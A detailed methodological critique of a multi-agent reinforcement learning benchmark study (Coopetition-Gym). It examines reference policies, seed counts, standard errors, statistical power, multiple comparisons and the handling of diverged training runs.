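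Action scaling could explain why IPPO, IA2C and self-play PPO perform so badly. In the interdependence games, their mean returns lie between 13,489 and 14,644, below the 17,595 of random play. That alone doesn't prove an error, because in the joint project two agents that learn to keep everything earn 1,000 each, while two random agents earn 1,250. But in the basic game with synergy, the equilibrium return is 148 per step and random play earns about 138, so a competent learner should beat random play. In Stable-Baselines3, an untrained PPO or A2C policy draws actions from a normal distribution with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the library clips negative contributions to 0. Unless the code rescales actions, such an agent starts by contributing about 0.4 out of 100 on average. Soft actor-critic rescales its actions automatically. Printing each algorithm's first hundred contributions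 would show whether scaling is the problem.

### The reference policies

The fixed policies are the simplest baselines. The random policy picks a new contribution at every step, and 101 constant policies contribute 0%, 1%, and so on up to 100% of the endowment. The constant policies show how payoffs depend on a steady level of cooperation, and they are also strong competitors. Coopetition-Gym reports that always contributing half beat every learning algorithm in an earlier evaluation on ten games, a result that would not appear in a ranking of only the learning algorithms.

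Constant policies also make good software tests, because their payoffs are easy to calculate. Under the published team-production formula, four members who always contribute 50 should together earn about 82,000 per episode. A random team should earn about 52,200.

In self-play, tit-for-tat's scores mainly reflect its opening contribution, because two copies that open with the same contribution keep repeating it, like the two matchers in the joint project. Pant and Yu take its good scores as a sign that conditional reciprocity is a strong baseline, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

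The seven computed policies, which Pant and Yu call oracles, come from the games' equations. Two of them are the same social optimum under different names. To compare an algorithm with its reference, they use the percentage gap:

gap = (R_algorithm − R_reference) / |R_reference| × 100

R is the mean return. The reference depends on the class:

| Class | Reference policy | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
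| Interdependence | Equilibrium | What self-interested players would do |
| Trust | Trust-aware equilibrium | The same, allowing for changes in trust |
| Collective action | Loyalty optimum | Upper bound on cooperation |
| Reciprocity | Bounded reciprocity | Upper bound on cooperation |

A gap of zero therefore means equilibrium play in one class of games and the best possible cooperation in another. Averaged over each class, ISAC's return is about 180% above the references in the interdependence games and 6% above them in the trust games. This difference does not show that ISAC handles interdependence better. In the basic game with synergy, even the best joint contribution yields only 0.3% more than the equilibrium, so a lead of 180% suggests that the reference is weak or that the returns include other terms.

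The references also vary within classes. In the results table, one interdependence game has the trust-aware reference and one trust game has the plain equilibrium, although the paper lists one reference for each class. The two games are probably Renault–Nissan and Samsung–Sony, because Pant and Yu validated the first with their trust model and the second with their interdependence model.

### Beating an upper bound

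In all five collective action games, ISAC scored higher than the loyalty reference:

| Game | ISAC | Loyalty reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache project | 5,539,736 | 5,484,826 | +1.00% |
| Coalition formation | 424,560 | 421,152 | +0.81% |
| Loyalty team | 124,120 | 123,359 | +0.62% |
| Public goods | 183,372 | 182,166 | +0.66% |
| Team production | 90,548 | 89,390 | +1.29% |

Pant and Yu report that ISAC beat their upper bound for every seed. This is possible because they define the bound as the highest return of any policy that plays the same action at every step, and a policy that varies its action can do better. Suppose a game has two steps and each unit contributed costs 1. Units contributed in the first step pay back 3 in the second, and units contributed in the second step pay back nothing. Contributing 10 both times yields a gain of 10, the best a constant policy can do,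 while contributing 10 and then 0 yields 20. Games with trust or loyalty can have this structure because early contributions build trust or loyalty that pays off later. Constant policies also give every player the same percentage, which may not be best when players have different roles.

Pant and Yu conclude that ISAC found such adaptive sequences. But the largest gap is in team production, where timing should not help. Under the published formula, payoffs there depend only on current efforts, and the team does best when everyone contributes 50 at every step. A reference contribution of 49 instead of 50 would alone produce a gap of about 1.3%.

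However, the software may not use the published formula. Pant and Yu write that ISAC's contributions in these games settled between 35% and 45% of the maximum. In team production, an effort of 20 out of 50 would earn 114 per step under the published formula, far below the 205 for full effort. The documentation gives a joint optimum of 18.4, or 37% of the maximum, which fits ISAC's behaviour much better. Besides the bonus that the formula omits, Pant and Yu say the team's output comes from a geometric mean of the contributions. If the software uses different payoffs, the equilibrium and optimum calculated from the published formula don't apply to the recorded returns.

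ISAC's lead is also uncertain. The mean of the five reference returns above is 1,260,179, which puts ISAC's average about 1% ahead. But a summary table in the same paper lists the loyalty reference's average as 1,295,480, which puts ISAC 1.8% behind.

A researcher could test whether timing explains the lead by replacing each ISAC agent's contributions with that agent's average over the episode and replaying the game. If the return falls below the reference, the timing was valuable. If ISAC's lead remains, either the reference was not the best constant policy or the agents gained by contributing different amounts from one another. To get a better reference, an optimiser could search over all the contributions in an episode, or 400 numbers for four players and 100 steps. This search would include the adaptive plans that constant policies leave out, though the best sequence it finds would not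 be a proven upper bound.

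## Planning seeds and reporting standard errors

ISAC's lead of about 1% over the loyalty reference is a difference between averages over a few runs, and ISAC's average would change if someone retrained it with new seeds. Readers can judge such a lead only if they know how much the averages usually vary. Researchers can reduce this variation by planning enough runs before they start.

### What a seed changes

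The seed determines each agent's initial network weights, the contributions it tries while exploring, which stored experiences it learns from, and any random starting values in the game. In a mixed-motive game, small differences between runs can grow because each agent learns from its partner's early choices. In the joint project, two copies of an algorithm might learn to match each other's contributions in one run and to keep everything in the next.

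Each new seed therefore gives an independent observation of the algorithm, but repeating an old one usually just reproduces the earlier result. Pant and Yu ran 267 combinations of algorithm, game and reward with seed 99 on each of two rented systems and got identical results every time. The second set of runs confirmed that the software was reproducible but added no information about the algorithms. Runs with the same seed can still differ because graphics processors can introduce randomness that the seed doesn't control, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

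Evaluation episodes are not independent observations of the algorithm. After training, a researcher lets the finished policies play, say, 100 episodes and averages the returns. All 100 episodes use the same trained networks, so a high average may reflect one lucky run. With R runs and E episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is

V_run / R + V_episode / (R · E)

V_run is the variance between runs, and V_episode is the variance between episodes of the same run. Adding episodes to each run shrinks only the V_episode term. Suppose that seven runs have 100 episodes each, that the run averages have a standard deviation of 5.7, and that episodes within a run have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the mean is then 2.16. Playing 10,000 episodes per run instead of 100 lowers it only to 2.13, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 1.53. A researcher who treated the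 700 episodes as independent would report 0.43, a fifth of the correct value.

The evaluation protocol of Coopetition-Gym encourages this mistake. It describes 100 episodes as "sufficient for statistical significance", and its sample script prints the standard deviation across episodes next to the mean. Coopetition-Gym also presents an earlier evaluation as 760 experiments with 76,000 episodes, but these covered 20 algorithms on ten games, so there were fewer than four experiments per algorithm-game pair on average.

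Pant and Yu make the policies deterministic for evaluation. If a game also has no chance events and always starts in the same state, the agents play the same episode 100 times. The standard deviation across episodes is then zero, however much results vary between training runs.

Agents in the same run are not independent either. If both firms in the joint project always earn the same return, seven runs produce 14 returns but only seven independent observations. Counting all 14 would shrink the standard error by almost 30% without adding any information. When one agent exploits the other, their returns are negatively correlated. Researchers can avoid both problems by calculating one number per run, such as the group's total payoff, or by analysing each seat separately.

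### Seven returns, worked through

Suppose seven runs of an algorithm end with average returns, in payoffs, of 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105 and 108. Their mean is 100. The squared differences from the mean add up to 196, which gives

standard deviation = √(196/6) = 5.72

standard error = 5.72/√7 = 2.16

95% interval = 100 ± 2.447 × 2.16 = 100 ± 5.3

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary. Here, a single run's result typically differs from 100 by about 6. More runs make the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate but don't systematically reduce it. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean, and it falls as the number of runs grows.

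The interval gives a plausible range for the mean that an unlimited number of runs would produce. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain that true mean. The multiplier 2.447 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from seven runs. The interval would contain the true mean only about 90% of the time with the more familiar multiplier of 1.96, and only 64% of the time with an error bar of one standard error. These percentages assume that returns are roughly normally distributed.

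A new run can easily fall outside the interval for the mean, because the 95% range for a single run is 100 ± 2.447 × 5.72 × √(1 + 1/7), or about 85 to 115. Pant and Yu expect a repeated run to stay within one standard error of the published learning curve, which is reasonable if it uses the same seed. With a new seed, a run of the example algorithm would fall within one standard error of the mean only about a quarter of the time.

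Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms perform equally well, so a researcher comparing them needs an interval for the difference between their means. Suppose a second algorithm has a mean of 107 and the same spread as the first. Its interval runs from 101.7 to 112.3 and overlaps with the first algorithm's, which ends at 105.3. But the difference of 7 has a standard error of 3.05 and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 13.7, which excludes zero.

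### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two algorithms have n runs each and the same standard deviation σ. The difference between their means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed one is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference δ were exactly that large, the test would detect it only half the time. For a detection rate of 80%, which statisticians call 80% power, δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

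δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ · √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

| True difference, in standard deviations | In the example, in points | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8.6 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 252 |

Halving the detectable difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed because it uses the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution. An exact calculation adds about one run to the larger numbers, and with seven runs per algorithm it raises the detectable difference from 1.5 to about 1.6 standard deviations. The basic design of the Coopetition-Gym study uses seven seeds, so it can reliably detect only large differences in a single game.

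The researcher also has to know σ, and a small pilot study estimates it poorly. With the seven returns above, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 3.7 to 12.6. To detect a difference of 5 points, the researcher would need 9 runs per algorithm at the lower end of this interval, 21 at the estimate of 5.7, and 100 at the upper end. Planning with a value above the estimate is safer.

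The spread can also change with the reward setting. Pant and Yu measured it by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When they switched from the integrated to the private reward, the coefficient rose by a median of 0.12 in the collective action games and 0.03 in the interdependence games. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.22, a researcher would need almost five times as many runs to detect the same percentage difference. Enough runs for the integrated reward may therefore be too few for the private one.

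Researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant at the 5% level produces false positives far more often than 5% of the time, because each repeated test is another chance for a false positive.

### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

The t-interval needs a formula for the standard error, and some scores have none. The bootstrap uses resampling instead. A program draws seven values from the seven returns with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean. It repeats this 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting means.

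For the seven returns, the bootstrap gives about 100 ± 3.9, compared with ± 5.3 from the t-distribution. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling in effect divides the sum of squared differences by 7 instead of 6, and because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. If returns are normally distributed, this nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 88% of the time.

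The problem is worse with three runs, where the bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest return to the highest. If the distribution of returns is symmetric, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs, although they averaged over many games.

A score that covers several games requires stratified resampling. If a class has five games with seven runs each, the program draws seven runs from each game, so every game keeps its weight. If it drew from all 35 runs together, one resample might contain three Apache runs and another twelve, and the interval would mostly reflect this changing mix. Pant and Yu used stratified resampling to compare algorithm families, which the ranking section discusses.

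A stratified interval shows how much the result would change with new seeds in the same games, but not how much it would change with other games. To estimate that, the program would have to resample the games as well, and with only five games per class the interval would usually be very wide.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as the main score across games. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. In the seven-run example, rounding down removes one run at each end, and the mean of the remaining five is again 100. If the best run had returned 308 instead of 108, the ordinary mean would rise to 128.6, while the interquartile mean would stay at 100.

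The same robustness can hide failures. If the worst run had collapsed to 0 instead of reaching 92, the ordinary mean would fall to 86.9, but the interquartile mean would still be 100. In games with trust, such a collapse may be the most important result. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) preferred the ordinary mean partly because it includes the worst runs, which matter to anyone who wants a reliable algorithm.

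The interquartile mean also requires scores on comparable scales. In the collective action class, returns in the Apache game are more than ten times those in any other game. Among 35 unscaled runs of ISAC, the interquartile mean would drop the eight highest, including all seven Apache runs. Researchers should therefore rescale the scores before combining games, and report the ordinary mean and the worst run as well. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example with the collapse, this plot would show that one run in seven had failed.

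### Ten runs or a hundred?

Published studies often use between three and ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues designed their tools for this range because more runs are impractical for most researchers, though ten are not always enough. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller samples from these runs. Intervals for the median score became reasonably narrow only at 50 to 100 runs. When they artificially raised an algorithm's scores, detecting the improvement with the median took 25 runs for a 25% increase and 100 runs for a 10% increase. The interquartile mean required fewer runs.

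More recent evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which a single agent has to earn rewards without exceeding a limit on unsafe behaviour. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how confidence intervals narrowed as they added seeds. The intervals shrank quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, so they used ten. The t-distribution predicts much the same pattern:

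| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | In the example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.1 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, and halving it again takes between ten and twenty runs in total. The interval may still be too wide when additional runs start to narrow it less. For example, ten runs are too few to distinguish two algorithms that differ by half a standard deviation, even though each further run narrows the interval only slightly by then.

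Jordan and colleagues tested whether the intervals are reliable. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic single-agent tasks, which gave them nearly exact values for the algorithms' true performance. From these runs they drew 1,000 artificial studies for each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-task pair, calculated bootstrap intervals for each study, and counted how often the intervals missed the true values. They report that, with all tasks weighted equally, the intervals missed too often unless a study had more than 100 runs per pair. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the minimum at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the tasks and scaled the scores. Even at 100 runs, the intervals were about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

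This test is stricter than many studies need. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, so they divided the permitted error rate of 5% by the 112 pairs of algorithm and task. If they split the result evenly between the two ends, each end of an interval depended on only about two of the 10,000 resamples. Bootstrap intervals are least accurate in these extreme tails. A t-interval for one algorithm on one game doesn't have this problem if the returns are roughly normal.

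Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for describing how an algorithm performs on one game, preferably reported with a t-interval, but they are too few to rank algorithms whose results are close. For the main comparison between two algorithms on one game, 16 runs each is a better starting point. No fixed number is enough if some runs diverge or the returns form separate clusters.

Jordan and colleagues argue, more radically, that rigorous rankings will often require more computation than researchers have, and that researchers should put more effort into experiments that explain why an algorithm works. Many of the checks described for Coopetition-Gym are of this kind. For example, testing whether LOLA's anticipation term changes its first update takes one seed and a few minutes.

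### Sixteen algorithms make 120 pairs

Sixteen algorithms form 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. If all the algorithms were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about six pairs would appear to differ, and the chance of at least one false difference would be more than 80%. Across 20 games, the researcher would expect about 120 false differences, and with three reward settings, about 360.

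The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly more powerful and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next smallest with 0.05/119, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A stricter level requires more runs for the same power:

| Planned comparisons | Level for each test | Runs per algorithm to detect 1 standard deviation | Runs per algorithm to detect 0.5 |
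|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 5% | 16 | 63 |
| One algorithm against the other 15 | 0.33% | 29 | 115 |
| All 120 pairs | 0.042% | 39 | 153 |

With seven runs per algorithm, a rank test can't confirm a difference between two algorithms after correcting for all 120 pairs. The test compares only the order of the returns, so its strongest possible result is that all seven runs of one algorithm beat all seven of the other. The p-value of that result, 2/3,432 or 0.058%, is above the corrected threshold of 0.042%, so the test needs at least eight runs per algorithm.

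Picking the algorithm with the highest mean score creates another bias. If 16 equally good algorithms each have a standard error of 2.16, the highest of the 16 means will on average be 3.8 points above their true value. A researcher can remove this bias by retraining the top few algorithms with new seeds and using only the new runs in the final comparison.

It also helps to limit the number of main comparisons. Someone who mainly wants to know whether centralised training helps could name one pair of closely matched algorithms before the study starts and report the other 119 comparisons as exploratory. Agarwal and colleagues avoid significance tests altogether, because readers tend to treat them as a yes-or-no verdict. They prefer to report the size of each difference with its interval. Wide intervals make the uncertainty visible, but they don't correct for multiple comparisons when a reader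 picks the most impressive of 120 results.

### What fills the 25,708 files

The basic design of Pant and Yu's study has 6,720 training runs, or 6,531 without the mean-field algorithm's nine two-player games. Either count is about a quarter of the 25,708 files in the training data, but Pant and Yu refer to the files as training runs and describe them mainly as the basic design.

Most of the others probably come from policies that don't learn. The folder for the integrated reward holds 16,835 files, which is exactly 7 × 2,405. The following breakdown, inferred from the study's design, fits this number:

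| Policies | Pairs of policy and game | Files with seven seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 101 constant policies | 2,020 | 14,140 |
| 16 learning algorithms | 311 | 2,177 |
| Random policy and tit-for-tat | 40 | 280 |
| Computed reference policies (remainder) | 34 | 238 |
| Total | 2,405 | 16,835 |

If each reference policy played the games for which Pant and Yu use it, there would be 35 pairs, one more than the remainder, so the breakdown is plausible but not quite exact. Under this breakdown, more than half of all the files contain constant contributions. A constant policy earns the same return with every seed in a game without chance events, so many of these files may repeat the same result seven times.

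There are 8,873 files outside this folder. Learning runs under the private and cooperative rewards account for 4,354 of them, which leaves 4,519. An experiment on network size could account for most of the remainder. It has eight games and five sizes, so if it used all 16 algorithms and seven seeds, it would have up to 4,480 runs. Pant and Yu also mention 8,683 runs with a recorded training curve, which supports the view that most of the files involve no learning.

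The breakdown raises the estimated cost of further runs. The main study cost $10,250, or about $0.40 per file, but constant policies cost almost nothing to run, so a learning run costs closer to a dollar on average. At that rate, the tuning experiment described earlier would cost about $2,500 instead of $1,000, and a hundred runs for each of the 933 combinations of learning algorithm, game and reward would cost on the order of $100,000. A more focused study, with one game from each class, one reward setting and 39 runs per algorithm, would take about 2,500 runs and could detect a difference of one standard deviation between any two algorithms within a game.

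The number of seeds also varies within the study. Pant and Yu started with seeds 99 to 105 and later added seeds 106 to 108 for some combinations, reporting about 1,770 additional runs, enough for roughly 590 of the 933 combinations. Three algorithms on the Apache game have 13 seeds. Such additions are harmless only if the choice of combinations did not depend on the first results. The side experiment on appropriation has the most seeds, with 30 for each algorithm at each setting, but it covers only the Samsung–Sony game.

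### Standard deviations that mix games with seeds

Pant and Yu's table of results by class gives each algorithm's mean and standard deviation across all the games and seeds in the class. For ISAC in the collective action games, the mean is 1,272,300 and the standard deviation is 2,278,640. ISAC's average returns in the five games range from 90,548 in team production to 5,539,736 in the Apache game. These five averages alone have a standard deviation of 2.1 million with the population formula or 2.4 million with the sample formula. The published standard deviation therefore reflects almost entirely the much larger returns in the Apache game.

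No standard error for ISAC's average can be recovered from this number. Dividing it by the square root of 50, for five games with ten seeds each, gives about 322,000, but this treats the difference between team production and Apache as if it were random variation between runs. A correct calculation would start with the standard deviation across seeds in each game. If sₖ is that standard deviation in game k and nₖ the number of runs, the standard error of the average over five games is

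√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + … + s₅²/n₅) / 5

ISAC beats the loyalty reference with every seed, which is unlikely to be luck and also limits how large the standard error can be. If the reference has the same return for every seed, the standard error of ISAC's mean return can't exceed its average lead. It reaches this limit only when one run is far above the reference and all the others equal the reference. In the Apache game, the limit is 54,910, or 1% of ISAC's return.

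The mixed standard deviations also distort the reported effect sizes. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. Pant and Yu compare the best independent learner with the best algorithm with centralised training and find values below 0.2 in every class. These values are small because the standard deviation includes the differences between games. Pant and Yu attribute them partly to "tight per-cell variance", but a small variance would make d larger. In the collective action class, ISAC leads MASAC by about 134,000, but the standard deviation is more than 2 million, so d is about 0.06. Within a single game, the same percentage lead could be many standard deviations.

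The table's N column gives the number of games, not the number of runs. The table also lists five reciprocity games for the mean-field algorithm, which appears to be an error because only three of them have more than two players.

Pant and Yu do not report standard errors for individual games, but they provide a command that calculates them from the released data. Anyone who wants to use the rankings should run it and check how many seeds each mean is based on.

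### A model results row

The seven returns from the worked example would fill a row like this:

| Algorithm | Training reward | Score | Runs finished / planned | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% t-interval | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Private | Group's total payoff | 7 / 7 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 94.7 to 105.3 | 92 and 108 |

Each game and reward setting needs its own row. The reporting checklist of Coopetition-Gym already asks for the software version, seeds, algorithm settings, hardware, training time and a link to the code. A report should also state:

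- how many runs the researcher planned, started and finished for each row, and what happened to any that are missing
- when the researcher chose the number of runs, and whether anyone added seeds after seeing results
- whether the score counts payoffs or rewards, and whether it belongs to one seat or the whole group
- how long training lasted, and whether the score comes from the final policy or the best one saved during training, since the best one gives higher scores
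- how many evaluation episodes each run had, and whether the policies chose their actions at random
- whether each "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and how the researcher calculated it
- how large a difference the study could detect with 80% power
- which comparisons the researcher planned, how many others they made, and how they corrected for them
- how they scaled and weighted the games in any combined score
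- where readers can find the score of every single run

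## Handling runs that diverge or split into clusters

A mean with a standard error makes sense if every run produced a return and the returns spread around one typical value. Some of the Coopetition-Gym results don't meet the first condition, because diverged runs have no return to average. When a number in a network grows too large for the computer to store, later calculations can produce NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to everything computed from it. Other results don't seem to meet the second condition, because some runs had returns far below the rest.

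### The failure on the Apache game

Pant and Yu trained MADDPG and two of its variants on the Apache game with 13 seeds per reward setting. This is how many runs diverged:

| Algorithm | Integrated | Cooperative | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| MATD3 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| M3DDPG | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Total | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 | 4 of 39 |

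ISAC, MASAC and LOLA finished under all three rewards. A study would have found three algorithms broken if it had used only the integrated reward, but mostly stable if it had used only the private reward.

Pant and Yu considered three possible causes of divergence: including the partners' payoffs in the reward, larger rewards, and a critic learning rate that is too high. Larger rewards do not fit the cooperative results, because all 39 cooperative runs diverged even though the published formula averages all payoffs. For the same behaviour, that average is no larger overall than the private reward, and it usually varies less. Reward size could be the cause only if the code sums the payoffs instead of averaging them.

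All four private failures also occurred on seeds 106 to 108, which Pant and Yu added after the original seven. For M3DDPG, these three seeds failed and the other ten did not. If every seed were equally likely to fail, the chance of the three failures falling on these seeds would be 1 in 286. M3DDPG also diverged 21 times in five other games, again only on seeds 106 to 108. Those seeds had at most 45 runs in these games, while the original seeds had 105 runs and no failures. Seed numbers are arbitrary, so something else about the later runs probably changed.

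On the Apache game, the length of training may explain the failures. The ten M3DDPG runs that finished had a mean return of about 213,000, close to what MADDPG and MATD3 reached after 600,000 steps and far below the 643,000 they reached after a million steps. The one MATD3 failure was a million-step run. If only seeds 106 to 108 were trained for a million steps, the failure rate under the private reward would be 4 of 9 for full-length runs, compared with 4 of 39 for all runs.

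### 135 runs that failed at the same step

To find the cause, Pant and Yu ran a second experiment on the Apache game. They tested every combination of the three algorithms, the three rewards, five seeds and three critic learning rates (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001), for a total of 135 runs of 100,000 steps each. In every run, the recorded return was normal at step 60 and NaN at step 120.

The timing of the failure is approximate. Each episode of this game has 60 steps and the program probably records one return per episode, so the failure could have happened anywhere in the second episode. The returns at step 60 were identical for all 27 combinations with the same seed, which suggests that learning had not started by then.

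These early failures also occurred under the private reward and at a hundredth of the default critic learning rate, so they need neither shared payoffs nor a high critic learning rate. The experiment also rules out the differences in reward size between the three settings as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out reward size altogether, although Pant and Yu conclude that it does. Payoffs in the Apache game are very large in all three settings, and Pant and Yu later link the failure to the game's "reward scale". Repeating a few runs with every reward divided by 1,000 would directly test whether reward size contributes to the failures.

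The lowest learning rate also makes a gradual runaway unlikely. In a runaway, the critic overestimates the value of an action, the policy moves towards that action, and the critic then learns from its own inflated estimate. This takes many updates. If the critic uses Adam, the most common optimiser, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, sixty updates would change a weight by about 0.0006, far too little to make a healthy network overflow.

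A single overflow is a better candidate. Pant and Yu's code can run the updates of these three algorithms partly in lower numerical precision. If it uses the usual 16-bit format, it can't store numbers above 65,504, and ISAC's mean return in this game works out at about 92,000 per step. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its size, so an infinite gradient produces NaN at any learning rate. However, MASAC uses the same lower precision and finishes, so precision can't be the whole explanation. A few runs at full precision would show whether it matters.

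Pant and Yu attribute the difference between the two experiments to when learning starts. The long runs collect more experience before their first update, so their failures first appear at step 300 instead of step 120. They argue that the extra experience lets some runs escape under the private reward, while none escape under the other two rewards.

This account fits the counts but was not tested. It is unclear why only three additional episodes of experience would prevent failure in 35 of 39 private runs but in none of the other 78. The account also does not explain why the private failures fall on three consecutive seeds. A direct test would vary only the number of steps before learning starts, using 60, 240, 1,000 and 10,000. Most of these runs could stop within a few hundred steps of the first update. In the original experiment, more than 99% of the steps came after the failure and provided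 no further information.

It is still unclear whether the Apache game has five or six agents, which also matters here. If the two experiments used different numbers, they trained critics with different inputs, and their results are not directly comparable. Researchers can settle this with the software, since Coopetition-Gym's example code reads the team size from the game in each of four project phases. Anyone repeating the experiment should record the team size.

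The installation test would have caught the problem early if it had also checked that every return and network weight was finite, which takes one line of code. The 500-step test described earlier checked only for program errors, and NaN does not cause one, so these algorithms passed on the Apache game.

### Exclude, penalise or count

Suppose a stable algorithm finishes all ten of its runs with a mean return of 100. An unstable one finishes six runs with a mean of 110 and diverges in the other four. A random policy earns 50 in this game. The comparison then depends on how the researcher treats the four missing returns:

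| Treatment of diverged runs | Stable algorithm | Unstable algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 100 | 110 |
| Give them the random policy's return | 100 | 86 |
| Give them zero | 100 | 66 |
| Report the completion rate beside the mean | 100 (10 of 10) | 110 (6 of 10) |

Excluding diverged runs puts the unstable algorithm first, although someone who trains it once has a 40% chance of getting nothing usable. Pant and Yu take this approach, treating NaN as a missing value rather than a low score and leaving it out of both the ranking and any average.

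One argument for excluding diverged runs is that they are easy to recognise, so a user with enough time can discard them and try again. The unstable algorithm would need an average of 1.67 attempts to deliver 110. But the additional attempts take computing time, and M3DDPG is especially slow on the Apache game. Retraining also doesn't help when every run diverges, as happened under the integrated reward.

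The remaining runs may not be typical either. If unlucky starts cause both low returns and divergence, excluding the diverged runs raises the mean. Exclusion could also lower an algorithm's mean, if the diverged runs had high returns before they failed. In the collective action games, 14 MASAC runs diverged under the integrated reward, on average 83% of the way through training. Before they diverged, their returns were 5.3 times those of the stable runs, though part of that ratio may come from differences between games.

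Using a floor score ensures that every failure counts, but the choice of floor is arbitrary. In the example, the unstable algorithm wins if the floor is above 85 and loses if it is below. Zero is a poor choice in games where returns can be negative. Three of seven MASAC runs in the negotiation game ended between −14,736 and −6,223 under the private reward, so a floor of zero would rank a crashed run above these finished ones. The random policy's return is easier to defend, because a user whose training failed could always play randomly instead.

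The best default is to report the completion rate alongside the mean of the finished runs, since this keeps reliability and performance separate. If a ranking needs a single number, the researcher should choose the floor before seeing the results and also report the break-even floor, which is 85 here. When no run finishes, the table should show "0 of 13" and no mean. Leaving the game out changes the algorithm's average over that class of games, which affects the rankings.

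Completion rates are uncertain too. An algorithm that diverges in 35% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing seven runs in a row. Even 13 completed runs out of 13 are compatible with a divergence rate of about 20%.

### Finite fractions and two kinds of gap

Pant and Yu's software recorded all 25,708 runs as successful because each reached its last step, with or without valid numbers. They therefore added a second measure, the finite fraction:

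finite fraction = finite returns recorded during training / all returns recorded during training

A run that never produces NaN scores 1. A MASAC run that diverges 83% of the way through scores about 0.83, while one of the short Apache runs scores less than 0.001 if the program recorded one return per episode. Neither has a valid final return, but the MASAC run had a working policy for most of its training. The software saves a copy every 100,000 steps, so a researcher could score an earlier copy. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would have to score every algorithm at that same step. The Apache run has no trained policy to recover.

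The finite fraction detects only numerical failure. Pant and Yu report that MASAC ended with the same return, 114,833, in six runs of the coalition game under the private reward. They regard this as another form of MASAC's instability, but a run stuck at one value still has a finite fraction of 1.

The published failure counts do not fully agree. Pant and Yu found 68 runs with a finite fraction below 1 among the 8,683 with a recorded training curve. But the table above contains 82 diverged runs, and Pant and Yu list another 22 outside the Apache game. The recorded curves may omit some of the later seeds. It is also unclear which games MASAC failed in. One passage places its failures in the collective action games and another in partner hold-up, but none appear in the list of 22. Anyone who uses the data should recount the failures from the individual files.

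Pant and Yu's tables mark diverged runs with × and runs that they could not finish in time with †. The distinction is useful because a diverged run is evidence about the algorithm, whereas an unfinished one is mainly evidence about the computing budget and might still have produced a good return. For results marked †, they fall back on the original seven seeds. They call this rule pre-registered, but it includes the Apache failures as an example, so they apparently wrote at least this version after seeing those failures.

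### A test before the claim

A simple average can still misrepresent finished runs if they settle in different equilibria, as in the joint project. But with only a few runs, a gap between high and low returns often appears by chance.

Hartigan's dip test measures how badly a set of returns fits a distribution with one peak. Let F(x) be the share of runs with a return of at most x. For any single-peaked distribution, the corresponding curve G(x) gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters make F rise, level off and rise again, which no such G can follow closely. The dip is the smallest gap that the best-fitting G can achieve:

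dip = minimum over all single-peaked G of the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Two tight clusters of equal size, far apart, give a dip close to its maximum of 0.25. The p-value is the share of random samples of the same size, usually drawn from a uniform distribution, that have a dip at least as large.

Pant and Yu's rule is to run the dip test before explaining any returns that appear to form two clusters. They claim two clusters only if p is below 0.05, and consider ten runs the minimum and 16 comfortable. In the side experiment on appropriation, ISAC took more from the joint project than expected at one setting, and they suspected that the seeds had split into two groups. With 30 runs, the test gave a dip of 0.055 and p = 0.88, so they withdrew that explanation.

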